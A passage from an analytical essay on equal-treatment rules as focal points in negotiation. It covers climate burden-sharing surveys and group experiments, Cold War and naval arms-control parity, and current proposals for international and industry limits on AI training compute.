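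Kesternich, Löschel and Ziegler (2021), in *Negotiating weights for burden sharing rules in international climate negotiations*, found the same pattern among delegates to the UN conferences in Cancún in 2010 and Durban in 2011. They contacted 5,840 people, and 329 from 112 countries answered the relevant question. Each delegate divided 100 per cent among seven rules and could add another. The table gives the average weights for five of the rules. Most of the remaining weight went to versions of "polluter pays" that assign emissions to the countries that consume the goods.

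| Delegates' countries | Equal per-capita shares | Grandfathering | Ability to pay | Polluter pays (current emissions) | Polluter pays (since 1990) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 20% | 7% | 16% | 20% | 13% |
| Other industrialised countries and allies | 19% | 11% | 16% | 15% | 12% |
| Brazil, China and South Africa | 9% | 8% | 15% | 14% | 21% |
| Small island states | 6% | 17% | 15% | 19% | 24% |
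| Other developing countries | 10% | 10% | 12% | 20% | 25% |

Delegates from industrialised countries gave equal per-capita shares about twice as much weight as delegates from developing countries did. Self-interest may explain why developing-country delegates gave them less weight. Kesternich and colleagues point out that emissions per person were rising in some developing countries while falling in many rich ones. As this gap narrows, a poor country gains less from equal shares and may do better under a rule based on past emissions or income. Developing-country delegates did give the most weight to emissions since 1990. Delegates from the fast-growing economies of Brazil, China and South Africa also gave less weight to current emissions than those from other developing countries did, as expected if they were acting out of self-interest.

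The rich countries' half is harder to explain this way. Many of their delegates would have had to buy permits under equal shares, but they gave that rule more weight than grandfathering, which would have suited them much better. Some probably thought equal shares were fair. Others may have been thinking of 2050, the end of the period in the question, when they expected the cost to be small. Some may also have preferred equal shares because the rule ignores past emissions, where their countries had a worse record.

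The survey has no answers from India, although the researchers contacted more than 60 Indian delegates. This is a serious gap because India is the most populous country that would gain from equal shares. The averages for small groups are also imprecise. For example, only 17 respondents came from small island states.

Fewer than 3 per cent of delegates put all their weight on one rule, and more than 80 per cent gave some weight to at least half the options. Kesternich and colleagues take this as a sign that delegates are willing to compromise. However, delegates gave up nothing by dividing percentages in a questionnaire, and the average weights, such as 12.7 per cent for equal per-capita shares, wouldn't give negotiators an obvious formula.

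### Citizens and equal emission rights

Surveys of the public find much stronger support for per-capita shares. *Majority support for global redistributive and climate policies* (Fabre, Douenne and Mattauch, 2025) reports a survey of 40,680 people in 20 countries from 2021 and 2022. Respondents gave their views on a world carbon budget that would keep warming to 2°C and be divided among countries as tradable shares, on several ways of setting those shares, and on a world carbon tax that would pay everyone the same basic income. The table gives the percentage in support among people who weren't indifferent.

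| Country | Shares in proportion to population | Shares in proportion to current emissions | Carbon tax with equal payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 87% | – | 49% |
| United Kingdom | 88% | 48% | 40% |
| Germany | 85% | 47% | 52% |
| France | 90% | – | 51% |
| Japan | 84% | 63% | 53% |
| Brazil | 84% | 53% | 76% |
| China | 96% | 86% | 92% |
| India | 91% | 77% | 88% |

Support for population-based shares was at least 84 per cent in every country, including those that would pay. Respondents judged each rule separately and could support as many as they liked, so this is weaker evidence against self-interest than if they had had to choose one. In India, 91 per cent favoured shares based on population and 77 per cent favoured shares based on current emissions, so many people must have supported both, although the second rule would give India less than half as much as the first.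 People who endorse both may find each appealing without having thought about what it implies. The figures for the United States and France also come from a differently worded question.

The carbon tax is a better test because respondents were told how much their spending would rise and how much they would get back. At the same carbon price, the tax and population-based permits have the same effect on incomes if governments divide the permit revenue equally among their citizens. But average support in high-income countries was 49 per cent for the tax and 88 per cent for population-based shares. Some of the difference may come from a dislike of taxes or a belief that a fixed limit works better. Even so, support for population-based shares probably depends partly on people not knowing the cost.

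People seem more inclined to favour their own country when they have to choose between rules. In *A Fair Share* (2013), Fredrik Carlsson and colleagues asked people in the United States and China to choose among rules based on past emissions, current emissions, income and equal rights per person. Respondents tended to prefer rules that would cost their own country less. They had to trade one rule off against another, whereas respondents in the 20-country survey could approve of every rule.

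### When people know they will pay

In 2023, Fabre and colleagues surveyed another 8,000 people in the United States, France, Germany, Spain and the United Kingdom about a proposed Global Climate Scheme. Companies would buy emission permits at auction, and the proceeds would fund a basic income for every adult in the world. The researchers told respondents the amounts at stake and checked that they understood that a typical person in their country would lose money and the world's poorest would gain. Despite this, 54 per cent of Americans supported the scheme, as did 71 per cent of Germans, 74 per cent of Britons, 80 per cent of French respondents and 81 per cent of Spaniards.

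People might exaggerate their support to look generous, so the researchers also measured it without asking directly. Some respondents saw a list of policies, and others saw the same list with the scheme added. Both groups said only how many policies they supported, so nobody had to reveal their view of the scheme. The difference between the two averages estimates the share of people who support it. In the United States the average was roughly 1.15 without the scheme and 1.67 with it, which implies about 52 per cent support, close to the 54 per cent who said yes when asked directly. In Europe the two methods gave 72 and 76 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance.

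The researchers also asked people to sign a petition for the scheme and said they would send the results to the head of state's office. Support hardly changed in the United States and fell by seven percentage points in Europe, to 69 per cent. In hypothetical elections, a progressive candidate who endorsed the scheme did not lose significantly in vote share in any country, and gained 11 percentage points in France.

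This is better evidence of belief than the earlier survey, because people supported the scheme while knowing that it would probably cost them money. But their support was not very firm. It was 11 points lower among Americans who first read three arguments for the scheme and six against, and 7 points lower among those who first wrote down what they saw as its advantages and disadvantages. A real campaign with well-funded opponents might reduce support further.

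It's also unclear how much people cared about the division itself. When they explained their views in their own words, they most often mentioned the benefit to the environment, and only about one in ten mentioned poverty. Someone who mainly wants to stop climate change might accept equal payments as part of a plan that seems likely to work, but be just as happy with another division.

### From approval to agreement

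Most of these questions asked which arrangements people liked, not what they expected others to accept. If nearly everyone thinks equal shares are fair but expects everyone else to reject them, equal shares will not be a focal point. Fabre and colleagues suggest that such expectations may help explain why politicians rarely discuss global redistribution. Policymakers may underestimate public support, or think that voters in some other important country would never agree. These are hypotheses, but if policymakers do underestimate public support, publishing the survey results could make equal shares more prominent.

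A survey can't show what a government would accept. People in the 2023 survey chose between the scheme and no scheme, but did not have to decide whether to hold out for a cheaper one. A negotiator who thinks per-capita shares are acceptable might still demand something better if the other side seems likely to give way. Governments also answer to industries that may care much more about the outcome than most voters do. In the 2004 survey, 84 per cent of respondents thought pressure from industry played an important role in the American position.

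Governments that agree on what is fair may still fail to reach a deal, because the fair division may fall outside the bargaining range. Athanasoglou (2021), in *On the existence of efficient, individually rational, and fair environmental agreements*, looks for agreements inside that range using a looser standard of fairness, which requires only that richer countries make percentage cuts at least as large as those of poorer ones. In a model with 15 regions and no payments between them, he finds an agreement that meets this standard, leaves every region better off and cuts world emissions by 17.5 per cent from their 2011 level.

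The looser standard fits within the bargaining range because many sets of cuts satisfy it, but this also makes it a weak focal point. Cuts of 10 per cent for poor countries and 20 per cent for rich ones would meet it, as would cuts of 15 and 16 per cent, and it gives governments no reason to settle on either.

### Paying together to avoid a loss

Group experiments show what people do when they need each other's money as well as approval. In *The Collective-Risk Social Dilemma and the Prevention of Simulated Dangerous Climate Change* (2008), Manfred Milinski and colleagues put students in groups of six and gave each of them €40. In each of ten rounds, every student could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the group raised €120, everyone kept their remaining money. If it fell short, everyone risked losing that money, with a probability the researchers set at 90, 50 or 10 per cent.

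The obvious contribution was an equal share of €20 each, or €2 per round, the middle of the three options. Whether it made sense to pay depended on the risk. With a 90 per cent risk, a student who paid nothing in a group that failed would keep €4 on average, so it was worth paying up to €36 to prevent failure. Many divisions of the €120 were acceptable to everyone, as in the demand game. With a 50 per cent risk, a student who paid nothing would keep €20 on average, the same as one who paid an equal share in a group that succeeded. With a 10 per cent risk, a student who paid nothing would keep €36 on average, so nobody who cared only about average winnings would pay more than €4.

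Five of the ten groups reached the target when the risk was 90 per cent, and the others narrowly missed it. Only one group succeeded at 50 per cent and none at 10 per cent. An obvious equal contribution wasn't enough when people had little to gain from reaching the target. Even at the highest risk, it didn't guarantee success, because each student could pay a little less than €20 and hope that someone else would make up the difference.

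Alessandro Tavoni and colleagues added unequal wealth in *Inequality, Communication, and the Avoidance of Disastrous Climate Change in a Public Goods Game* (2011). They kept the €120 target and the 50 per cent risk, but fixed the payments for the first three rounds. In some groups, everyone paid €2 per round. In others, three players paid €4 per round, which left them with €28, and the other three paid nothing and kept their €40. Every group had therefore raised €36 by the time players could choose their own payments. In half of the groups of each kind, players could also announce how much they intended to pay, but these announcements were not binding.

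| Starting position | Groups that reached the target without pledges | Groups that reached it with pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Unequal | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

In the unequal groups, "equal" could mean two things. If everyone paid another €14, their contributions would be equal from then on. If the rich players paid another €20 and the poor players €8, all six would have paid €20 over the whole game and would finish with the same amount. The same choice arises when countries decide whether to count past emissions.

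These two kinds of equality are the ends of the bargaining range, at least for players who care about average winnings and treat everyone with the same starting wealth alike. If everyone stopped paying and the group failed, a rich player would keep €20 on average and a poor player €14, so those are the most each would agree to pay from then on. To raise the remaining €84, each pair of one rich and one poor player had to pay €28, so the rich player's payment had to be between €14 and €20. Equal future payments put it at €14, which gave the whole gain to the rich players, while equal total payments put it at €20, which gave the whole gain to the poor ones.

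Successful groups tended to eliminate the inequality over the course of the game, so they ended near the second kind of equality. Rich players in these groups often showed early on that they were willing to pay more. They accepted the division at the expensive end of their range, so they weren't simply backing whichever kind of equality favoured them. But rich players who expected the poor players to refuse anything less would also have had a reason to pay, especially rich players who disliked the risk of losing everything.

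Pledges did not change anyone's payoffs, yet they helped most in the groups where two kinds of equality competed, raising the number of successful groups from two out of ten to six out of ten. This suggests that expectations mattered, though the pledges may also have worked partly because players felt bound to keep their word. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because each condition had so few groups.

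## Equal ceilings in nuclear and naval arms control

Many people think equal emission rights are fair, so it is hard to tell whether equality would help climate negotiators for any other reason. Arms control is a better test because hardly anyone in Washington or Moscow during the Cold War thought the other side deserved as many nuclear weapons as their own. Yet from 1974 the two governments built their agreements on long-range nuclear weapons around equal limits.

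### The unequal limits of SALT I

The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) ended in May 1972 with a five-year freeze on long-range missiles that allowed the Soviet Union 2,360 and the United States 1,710. President Ford writes in a memoir, reproduced by his presidential library, that two American advantages outside the freeze made up for the gap. The freeze did not cover heavy bombers, of which the United States had far more, or MIRVs, which let one missile carry several warheads to separate targets. The United States had put MIRVs on almost half its missiles, while the Soviet Union had deployed none. Soviet missiles, however, carried bigger warheads.

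The overall balance was arguable, but the Soviet total of 2,360 was plainly higher than the American total of 1,710. *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972) lists criticisms that officials should expect, including the charge that the agreement "ratifies not parity but Soviet superiority". That September, Senator Henry Jackson persuaded the Senate, by 56 votes to 35, to ask that no future treaty limit the United States to lower levels than the Soviet Union.

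A treaty that put the United States ahead would have satisfied Jackson, so his demand doesn't suggest he believed both countries were owed the same. But the Soviet government didn't want to be behind either. If one side insists that *x* ≥ *y* and the other that *y* ≥ *x*, they can only agree on *x* = *y*. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, this requires both sides to strongly dislike being behind (a large *α*), but neither has to dislike being ahead (*β* can be zero). The two sides must also agree on what *x* and *y* measure.

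### The Vladivostok figures

Ford met the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, near Vladivostok in November 1974. Before the meeting, the Americans had considered continuing the trade-off in SALT I, with more launchers for the Soviet Union and more MIRVed missiles for the United States. The defense secretary and the Joint Chiefs of Staff urged Ford to hold out for equal numbers, although they doubted the Soviets would agree.

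The American record of the talks, in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Vladivostok Summit* (1974), shows Ford telling Brezhnev that anything other than equivalence would be politically impossible in the United States. He said he needed equal numbers to win over Congress and the public. Brezhnev could believe that Ford faced this constraint without thinking that equality was right.

Brezhnev and Ford still had to settle a difference of 200 launchers. Brezhnev offered a limit of 2,400 each if Ford would promise in a separate letter not to build the last 200 before the end of 1985, when the agreement would expire. Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, wanted the United States to be free to start building them in January 1984. He explained that the administration had to show people at home that it had reached equivalence, and added that the extra American missiles would be of inferior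 quality and unable to reach Soviet targets. He may have been playing down the threat, but if he meant it, the United States was haggling over weapons it had little use for because the totals would otherwise look unequal.

The Office of the Historian's *Aide-Mémoire*, which records the agreed terms, allows each side 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers throughout the agreement, including up to 1,320 MIRVed missiles. Ford estimated that the Soviet Union would have to give up about 300 launchers. The document appeals to "equality and equal security" and says that each side is "entitled" to its total, but the agreement itself created this right.

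In March 1977 President Carter proposed a lower total of 1,800 to 2,000. The Soviet government refused, complaining that he was abandoning what Ford and Brezhnev had agreed. It would have had to make larger cuts than the United States, so its refusal may have had little to do with precedent. But the negotiators returned to the Vladivostok figures, and SALT II, which Carter and Brezhnev signed in 1979, set a limit of 2,400 that was to fall to 2,250. The Senate never approved the treaty, but both governments said they would keep to its limits, and the United States did so until 1986.

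### Equal numbers of what?

At Vladivostok, each leader wanted to count what the other side had more of. Brezhnev objected that the totals left out American aircraft based within reach of the Soviet Union and the missiles of American allies such as France. Ford suggested basing the agreement on throw-weight, the load a missile can carry, in which the Soviet Union was ahead. Brezhnev replied that they had already tried this and got nowhere.

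Launchers were easier to count than most of the alternatives because they were visible to satellites. The number of warheads inside a missile was not, so Kissinger said the United States would count a MIRVed missile as one whether it carried 3 warheads or 23. Two countries with 100 such missiles each could therefore be equal under the agreement even if one had 300 warheads and the other 2,300.

The negotiators also had to decide how to count bombers. A bomber with ordinary bombs counted as one delivery vehicle, but each air-to-surface missile with a range above 600 kilometres counted separately, so a bomber carrying 20 of them counted as 20 vehicles. According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Ford had offered to count ballistic missiles on aircraft. The agreed text said only "air-to-surface missiles", and the two governments then argued for years over whether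 this included cruise missiles, which the United States was developing.

Later agreements set equal limits on some things and left others unequal or unlimited.

| Agreement | Equal limits for each side | Unequal or left out |
|---|---|---|
| Vladivostok terms, 1974 | 2,400 launchers and bombers; 1,320 MIRVed missiles | Throw-weight; American aircraft in Europe; allies' missiles |
| SALT II, 1979 | 2,250 launchers and bombers after an initial period | 308 modern heavy missiles for the Soviet Union, none for the United States |
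| Conventional Forces in Europe, 1990 | 20,000 tanks for each alliance, with similar limits for other weapons | Navies |
| New START, 2010 | 1,550 deployed warheads; 700 deployed missiles and bombers | Stored warheads; short-range nuclear weapons |

All these limits were equal per party. In 1974 the Soviet and American populations were similar enough that dividing the 4,800 launchers and bombers by population would have given the Soviet Union about 2,600 and the United States about 2,200. When New START was signed, the United States had more than twice as many people as Russia, but the limits were still the same for both.

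Equality between alliances depends on who belongs to them. The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe set equal ceilings for NATO and the Warsaw Pact, which dissolved the next year. Most of the Pact's members outside the Soviet Union later joined NATO, so the equal ceilings no longer corresponded to two opposing sides. Russia suspended the treaty in 2007 and left it in 2023.

### The Washington ratio

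The Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922 used a simple but unequal rule for capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). It allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons each, Japan 315,000 tons, and France and Italy 175,000 tons each. The American, British and Japanese limits were in the ratio 5:5:3. Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, had based his proposal on the strength of the existing fleets, a form of grandfathering. He counted ships under construction, while Japanese naval experts wanted to exclude them, which would have brought Japan closer to its goal of 70 per cent of American tonnage.

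Japan's naval planners had a military reason for wanting 70 per cent. They thought that a fleet crossing the Pacific to attack would need to be about 50 per cent stronger than the defending fleet. The American fleet would be only 43 per cent larger than Japan's if Japan had 70 per cent of the American tonnage, but 67 per cent larger if Japan had 60 per cent.

The navy minister, Kato Tomosaburo, accepted 60 per cent because he thought Japan could not afford an arms race with the United States. In return, the United States and Britain promised not to strengthen their bases on many of their Pacific islands. American codebreakers had read telegrams from Tokyo allowing the delegation to settle for 60 per cent, so Hughes knew the Japanese could accept that figure. Kato's chief naval adviser, Kato Kanji, thought that Japan, as a sovereign state, had a right to parity and should accept no less than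 70 per cent.

Japanese critics judged the limits by national rank, and Japan was allowed only three tons of capital ships for every five allowed to the United States. Relative to population, Japan's limit was the higher of the two. It had about 56 million people to America's 106 million, so it was allowed 5.6 tons per thousand inhabitants, compared with 5.0 for the United States. Equal limits could also cause resentment, and many in France thought it humiliating to have the same limit as Italy.

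A further treaty in 1930 gave Japan equal tonnage in submarines and about 70 per cent in several other classes, but hardliners in the Japanese navy were still dissatisfied. In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty. At the next conference it demanded a "common upper limit" for all the major navies, which the United States and Britain refused. They had to defend territory and trade in several oceans, so equal fleets would have left Japan stronger in the western Pacific. The Washington limits expired at the end of 1936.

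The inequality gave Japanese opponents of the treaty a simple grievance and an obvious alternative to demand. It was probably not the main reason the treaty ended, since Japan had invaded Manchuria in 1931 and wanted a fleet strong enough to protect its expansion. The treaty also lasted 13 years, not much less than the 15 years of New START, which had equal limits. These two cases therefore don't show that equal limits last longer.

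### Zero, parity and round numbers

In a chapter of Schuessler and van der Rijt's *Focal Points in Negotiation* (2019), Mikhail Troitskiy suggests why some arms agreements are easier to challenge than others. He calls a solution a "non-equilibrium focal point" if one side could argue for another conspicuous solution nearby. The 5:5:3 ratio fits this description, because Japan could always argue for parity.

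Equal cuts and equal results can be rival focal points. Suppose one alliance has 100 tanks and the other has 60. If both cut by a quarter, they end up with 75 and 45. To reach 45 each, the first must give up 55 and the second only 15. In the talks on conventional forces in Europe, the Soviet Union wanted equal proportional cuts, which would have preserved its lead, while NATO wanted equal results. NATO's rule prevailed because Soviet interests changed. Troitskiy says the deadlock ended when Mikhail Gorbachev accepted the rule in 1988, because he thought the Soviet forces in Eastern Europe were excessive and unaffordable.

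A ceiling of zero avoids some of these arguments, because it doesn't matter whether the parties count missiles or warheads, or whether they divide the total equally, by population or in proportion to existing forces. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty to eliminate all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, although the Soviet Union had to destroy more of them. The parties still have to define what they are banning, and the treaty ended in 2019 after the United States accused Russia of deploying a missile with a prohibited range. A ban on all nuclear weapons would be unstable, because a state that secretly kept a few would gain a large advantage over states that had none.

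A round number was neither necessary nor sufficient for agreement. According to Troitskiy, American and Russian negotiators agreed on 1,550 warheads without much difficulty, and he thinks parties usually agree on numbers easily once they have settled the principle. In 2013 President Obama proposed cutting deployed warheads by up to a third, to the rounder figure of roughly 1,000 for each side. Some Russian officials had mentioned 1,000 as the lowest figure they could consider, but Russia did not take up the proposal, citing concerns about American missile defences.

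### Thirty votes out of fifty-one

In the nuclear test-ban talks of the 1990s, negotiators settled a dispute over inspections by splitting the difference. A council of 51 states would decide whether to inspect the site of a suspected secret test. Mordechai Melamud and Rudolf Schuessler describe the bargaining in another chapter of the same book. The United States first wanted inspections to go ahead unless a large majority of the council objected, then proposed requiring 17 votes in favour. Russia, China, India and Pakistan wanted 38 votes and later came down to 34. Nearly everyone accepted the chairman's proposal of a simple majority of 26, but China proposed 30, and the others agreed.

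It would be hard to find an independent reason for requiring 30 votes out of 51, about 59 per cent. The number stood out because it was halfway between 26 and 34. China could obtain a concession because the conference worked by consensus, but this doesn't explain why the parties settled on 30 instead of 29 or 31.

Melamud and Schuessler argue that the midpoint was also fair, because both sides had already made comparable concessions, but they doubt that fairness mattered much to China, which probably also wanted to show its growing power. The fairness of a midpoint also depends on which two positions the parties split. The midpoint between the earlier demands of 17 and 38 is 27.5, which is closer to the chairman's figure. China got a better result by treating his compromise as the other side's position.

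The United States lost little by agreeing. If 16 council members from North America and Europe voted with it, it would need 14 of the other 35 votes, instead of 10, to start an inspection. The compromise remains untested because the treaty has never entered into force.

### Was parity just a balance of power?

Parity may simply have reflected the two sides' roughly equal strength. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on equal limits only after the Soviet Union had caught up. In 1964, when the United States was far ahead, it proposed a freeze that would have preserved its lead. The Washington ratio likewise followed the strength of the existing fleets.

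Equal limits also left governments room to compete, because they could seek an advantage in whatever the limits did not cover. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that policymakers have pursued advantage as well as stability and disarmament, often in the same agreement. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) contends that the Reagan and George H. W. Bush administrations used the language of strategic stability to reshape the nuclear balance in America's favour.

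But a rough balance of power doesn't explain why the numbers had to be exactly equal. The two forces were so different that a limit of 2,400 for one side and 2,200 for the other, with more MIRVed missiles for the second, might have balanced them just as well.

New START is the best evidence against a purely power-based explanation. By 2010 Russia's economy was about a tenth the size of America's. When the treaty took effect in 2011, Russia had 521 deployed missiles and bombers, already well below the limit of 700, while the United States had 882 and had to make cuts. Limits based on existing forces would have been higher for the United States. Russia could still destroy the United States, which explains why the United States treated it as a serious rival. But this doesn't explain why the limits were equal, because Russia would have kept that ability with somewhat fewer warheads.

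Power seems to have determined which states could insist on equality, and the need for a defensible stopping place helps explain why they chose exactly equal numbers. A dislike of being behind also explains much of this evidence, and Troitskiy thinks Russia wanted parity for its own sake. But the two governments found unequal headline numbers hardest to accept, while they tolerated large differences in throw-weight and other measures that were harder for the public to compare. If they had cared only about being equally strong, these differences should have mattered as much as the number of launchers.

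### After New START

Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023 but said it would keep to the limits. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes an assessment that Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024. In September 2025 Russia offered to observe the limits for a year after the treaty ended, without verification. President Trump said the offer sounded like a good idea. But the United States had not replied when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, as Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*.

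Trump called for a new and improved treaty instead. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* mentions reports that the two countries had agreed to keep talking, but says both seemed ready to deploy more weapons. The equal limits were still well known and easy to state, but that wasn't enough to keep them in force once the United States wanted a different kind of agreement.

One American objection was that the treaty had only two parties. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's top arms control official, called a treaty with a single nuclear power "simply inappropriate" when the United States faced threats from several, according to RFE/RL. China refuses to join talks because it has only a fraction of the warheads that the United States and Russia have, according to The New Arab's *New START treaty expires, removing constraints on Russia and US nuclear arms* (2026).

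Outside estimates put China's total at about 600 warheads, most of them not deployed. If the United States, Russia and China all had a limit of 1,550, China could more than double its arsenal. If the limit were 600, the United States and Russia would have to cut their deployed warheads by more than half. Limits of 1,550, 1,550 and 600 would be close to existing levels, but their ratio would be about 5:5:2, and China could object to that as Japan objected to 5:5:3.

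## Rules of equal treatment in proposals to limit AI

China refuses to join nuclear arms talks with the United States, but the two countries are talking about AI. As of early December 2026, the subjects they have made public are incident warnings, safety testing and human control of weapons. These do not include a limit on how much computation either country may use to train AI models.

In September the US and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later said that each side will be able to warn the other directly about serious incidents, and that he expects them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026).

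President Trump and President Xi Jinping then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that the two had agreed no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). No written statement from the talks mentioned this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The two leaders are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

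China and the United States disagree about whether there should be international limits at all. At the UN Security Council in September, China called for restrictions and close cooperation on safety, while the United States rejected global governance of AI, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026). Trump told the UN that the United States was well ahead of China and everyone else, and that he meant to keep it there. We would expect both positions if each country were acting out of self-interest, since a common limit is more useful to the country that is behind.

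Even some people who want a limit on AI doubt that it is achievable. In September Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposed slowing the development of the most advanced models. Trump rejected a slowdown within days. Amodei conceded that the United States and China might not achieve a limit they could verify, as Hsiao (2026) notes in *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*.

The American position could change. The blog post *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites a poll in which 64 per cent of American adults thought AI was developing too fast. The Democrats' victories in the November midterm elections also make new AI legislation more likely. But even if the United States wanted to slow AI down, negotiators would still have to decide how to divide the burden.

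None of these reported positions includes a national share of compute, equal or otherwise. A government may have suggested one in a less public setting, but such shares have not become part of the public dispute.

The closest thing to national shares in recent policy was the AI Diffusion Rule, an export rule that the Biden administration issued in January 2025. It gave most countries outside a group of close allies the same basic cap on imports of advanced chips, about 50,000 over three years. India had the same cap as Switzerland, although it has about 160 times as many people. The United States imposed these equal limits on other countries and set none for itself. The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and its new chip-licensing rule rescinds it, according to UA.News' *US prepares licensing for AI chips for foreign data centers*.

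### What developing countries ask for

On 25 November a committee of the UN General Assembly approved a Russian draft resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57, with more than 40 abstentions. The sponsors, including Burkina Faso and Nicaragua, want to widen developing countries' access to the technology and stop a few companies and states from monopolising it. Brazil, Egypt, India and China voted in favour, according to Nakanune.ru's *Комитет ООН поддержал российскую резолюцию по регулированию ИИ* (2026). The full General Assembly is due to consider the draft in December.

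Some governments asked for influence as well as access. Cuba said developing countries needed a meaningful role in creating AI, using it and setting the rules for it. Zambia abstained from the committee's vote because poorer countries had no secure funding to participate fully in the next UN dialogue on AI governance, as EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports.

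The close vote understates support for wider access. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural, and the European Union complained that the draft interfered with a separate UN process. In July 2024, 140 countries had supported a Chinese resolution that also sought more access for developing countries, according to Vedomosti's *В Генассамблее ООН приняли резолюцию по ИИ, предложенную Россией* (2026). The Chinese resolution included equality among its principles, but it called for help and access rather than a fixed share of anything.

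In the climate talks, by contrast, the Africa Group repeatedly asked for a move to equal per-capita shares. One likely reason is that every country already burns fuel and can use a permit to emit, whereas a right to train large models is useless to a country without chips, electricity and engineers, unless it can sell that right. Access to models is also easier to grant, because a country can let others use its models without giving up its own computing power. At the BRICS summit in New Delhi in September, for example, Xi offered developing economies a China-led network for open-source AI.

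### Sharing the benefits

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) describes three things that leading AI countries could share: the resources needed to develop AI, such as computing power and data; access to finished systems; and money, such as part of companies' profits or tax revenue. None of these has to be shared equally. A fund could pay everyone the same amount or give more to people in greater need.

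The best option depends on what a country wants. Cheap access to a foreign model may be enough for a government interested mainly in economic growth. A government that wants to control its own technology needs chips and trained people, because a supplier can withdraw access. Dennis and colleagues warn that powerful states could threaten to cut off access to force weaker ones to change their policies. A legal right to a share of compute might offer some protection against such pressure, which is the best reason for a developing country to ask for a share instead of access.

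Leading states could also bring others into an agreement by offering benefits only to states that follow safety rules. Suppose a state expects to gain 10 units from developing AI freely and 6 under an agreement. It has no reason to sign unless the others offer it benefits worth more than 4. Such an offer can widen the bargaining range, but the states would still have to agree on its size, as they would with the payments accompanying a common carbon price.

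Benefit sharing that distributes chips or powerful models may also spread dangerous capabilities, which would defeat the purpose of a safety agreement. Some sharing may be unnecessary, because people in most countries can already use the leading chatbots. Sharing money avoids the safety problem more easily than sharing chips, but rich countries may be reluctant to pay.

### One ceiling for every training run

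A treaty can treat states equally without dividing anything among them. The simplest design is a global compute cap, which bans AI systems trained with more than an agreed amount of compute. Because the cap applies to each system separately, one developer's training run doesn't reduce how much compute others may use. Negotiators therefore don't have to choose between equal shares for states and equal shares for people.

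Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out a detailed proposal in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that wants governments to halt progress towards AI that surpasses humans at every mental task. Under their agreement, states would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (floating-point operations, a computer's basic arithmetic steps). Developers would need approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and could do smaller runs freely.

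The agreement would also ban clusters of more than 16 H100s (an advanced Nvidia chip), or their equivalent, outside monitored sites. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second. If a developer achieves 40 per cent of that in practice, 16 chips take about 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP and about five years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with a small hidden cluster could therefore avoid the approval process quite easily, but a banned run would be very slow.

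The same ceiling would require much larger cuts from some countries than from others. Suppose that without a treaty the largest training run would use 10²⁷ FLOP in one country, 10²⁶ in another and 10²² in a third. Under a ceiling of 10²⁴, the first two countries would have to cut their largest runs by 99.9 per cent and 99 per cent, while the third could carry on as planned. In the 2026 conference version of their proposal, Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would give up its lead in AI under the plan.

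States would not have equal authority either. The United States and China would be the only initial members of the council that runs the agreement, though they could admit others. Scher and colleagues argue that this reflects the real distribution of power, and that rules are easier to change when fewer states have to consent. India would have the same training limit as the United States but, at least at first, no vote on setting it. Cuba objected to this kind of exclusion at the UN.

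A ceiling at a power of ten is easy to state, and a government that has accepted 10²⁴ FLOP can refuse to raise it to 2 × 10²⁴ without seeming arbitrary. It would be harder to explain why the ceiling should not be 10²⁵. European Union law already uses 10²⁵ FLOP to identify models that may pose systemic risks, and a 2023 American executive order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶.

Scher and colleagues chose a low ceiling because nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous model, and they think setting it too high could be disastrous. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴, so developers could not repeat either run under the agreement. A government that wanted a higher ceiling could propose 10²⁵ and cite the European precedent.

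Better algorithms would also let developers build more capable models with the same compute, so a fixed compute ceiling alone would become less strict every year. The agreement would therefore restrict some research. Governments would look for violations through intelligence, whistleblowers and interviews with researchers, and inspectors would check that permitted training runs used only approved methods.

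### Common limits for companies

People in the AI industry have proposed equal limits on developers rather than states. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing development, according to *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits that every developer would promise not to cross until researchers were better at understanding and monitoring models. He did not suggest an initial level, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*.

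OpenAI took up the idea eight days later. It had paused training of its most capable models in September and cited the competitive disadvantage as a reason for common standards, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). A company can want the same limit for everyone for this reason without believing that its rivals are entitled to equal treatment.

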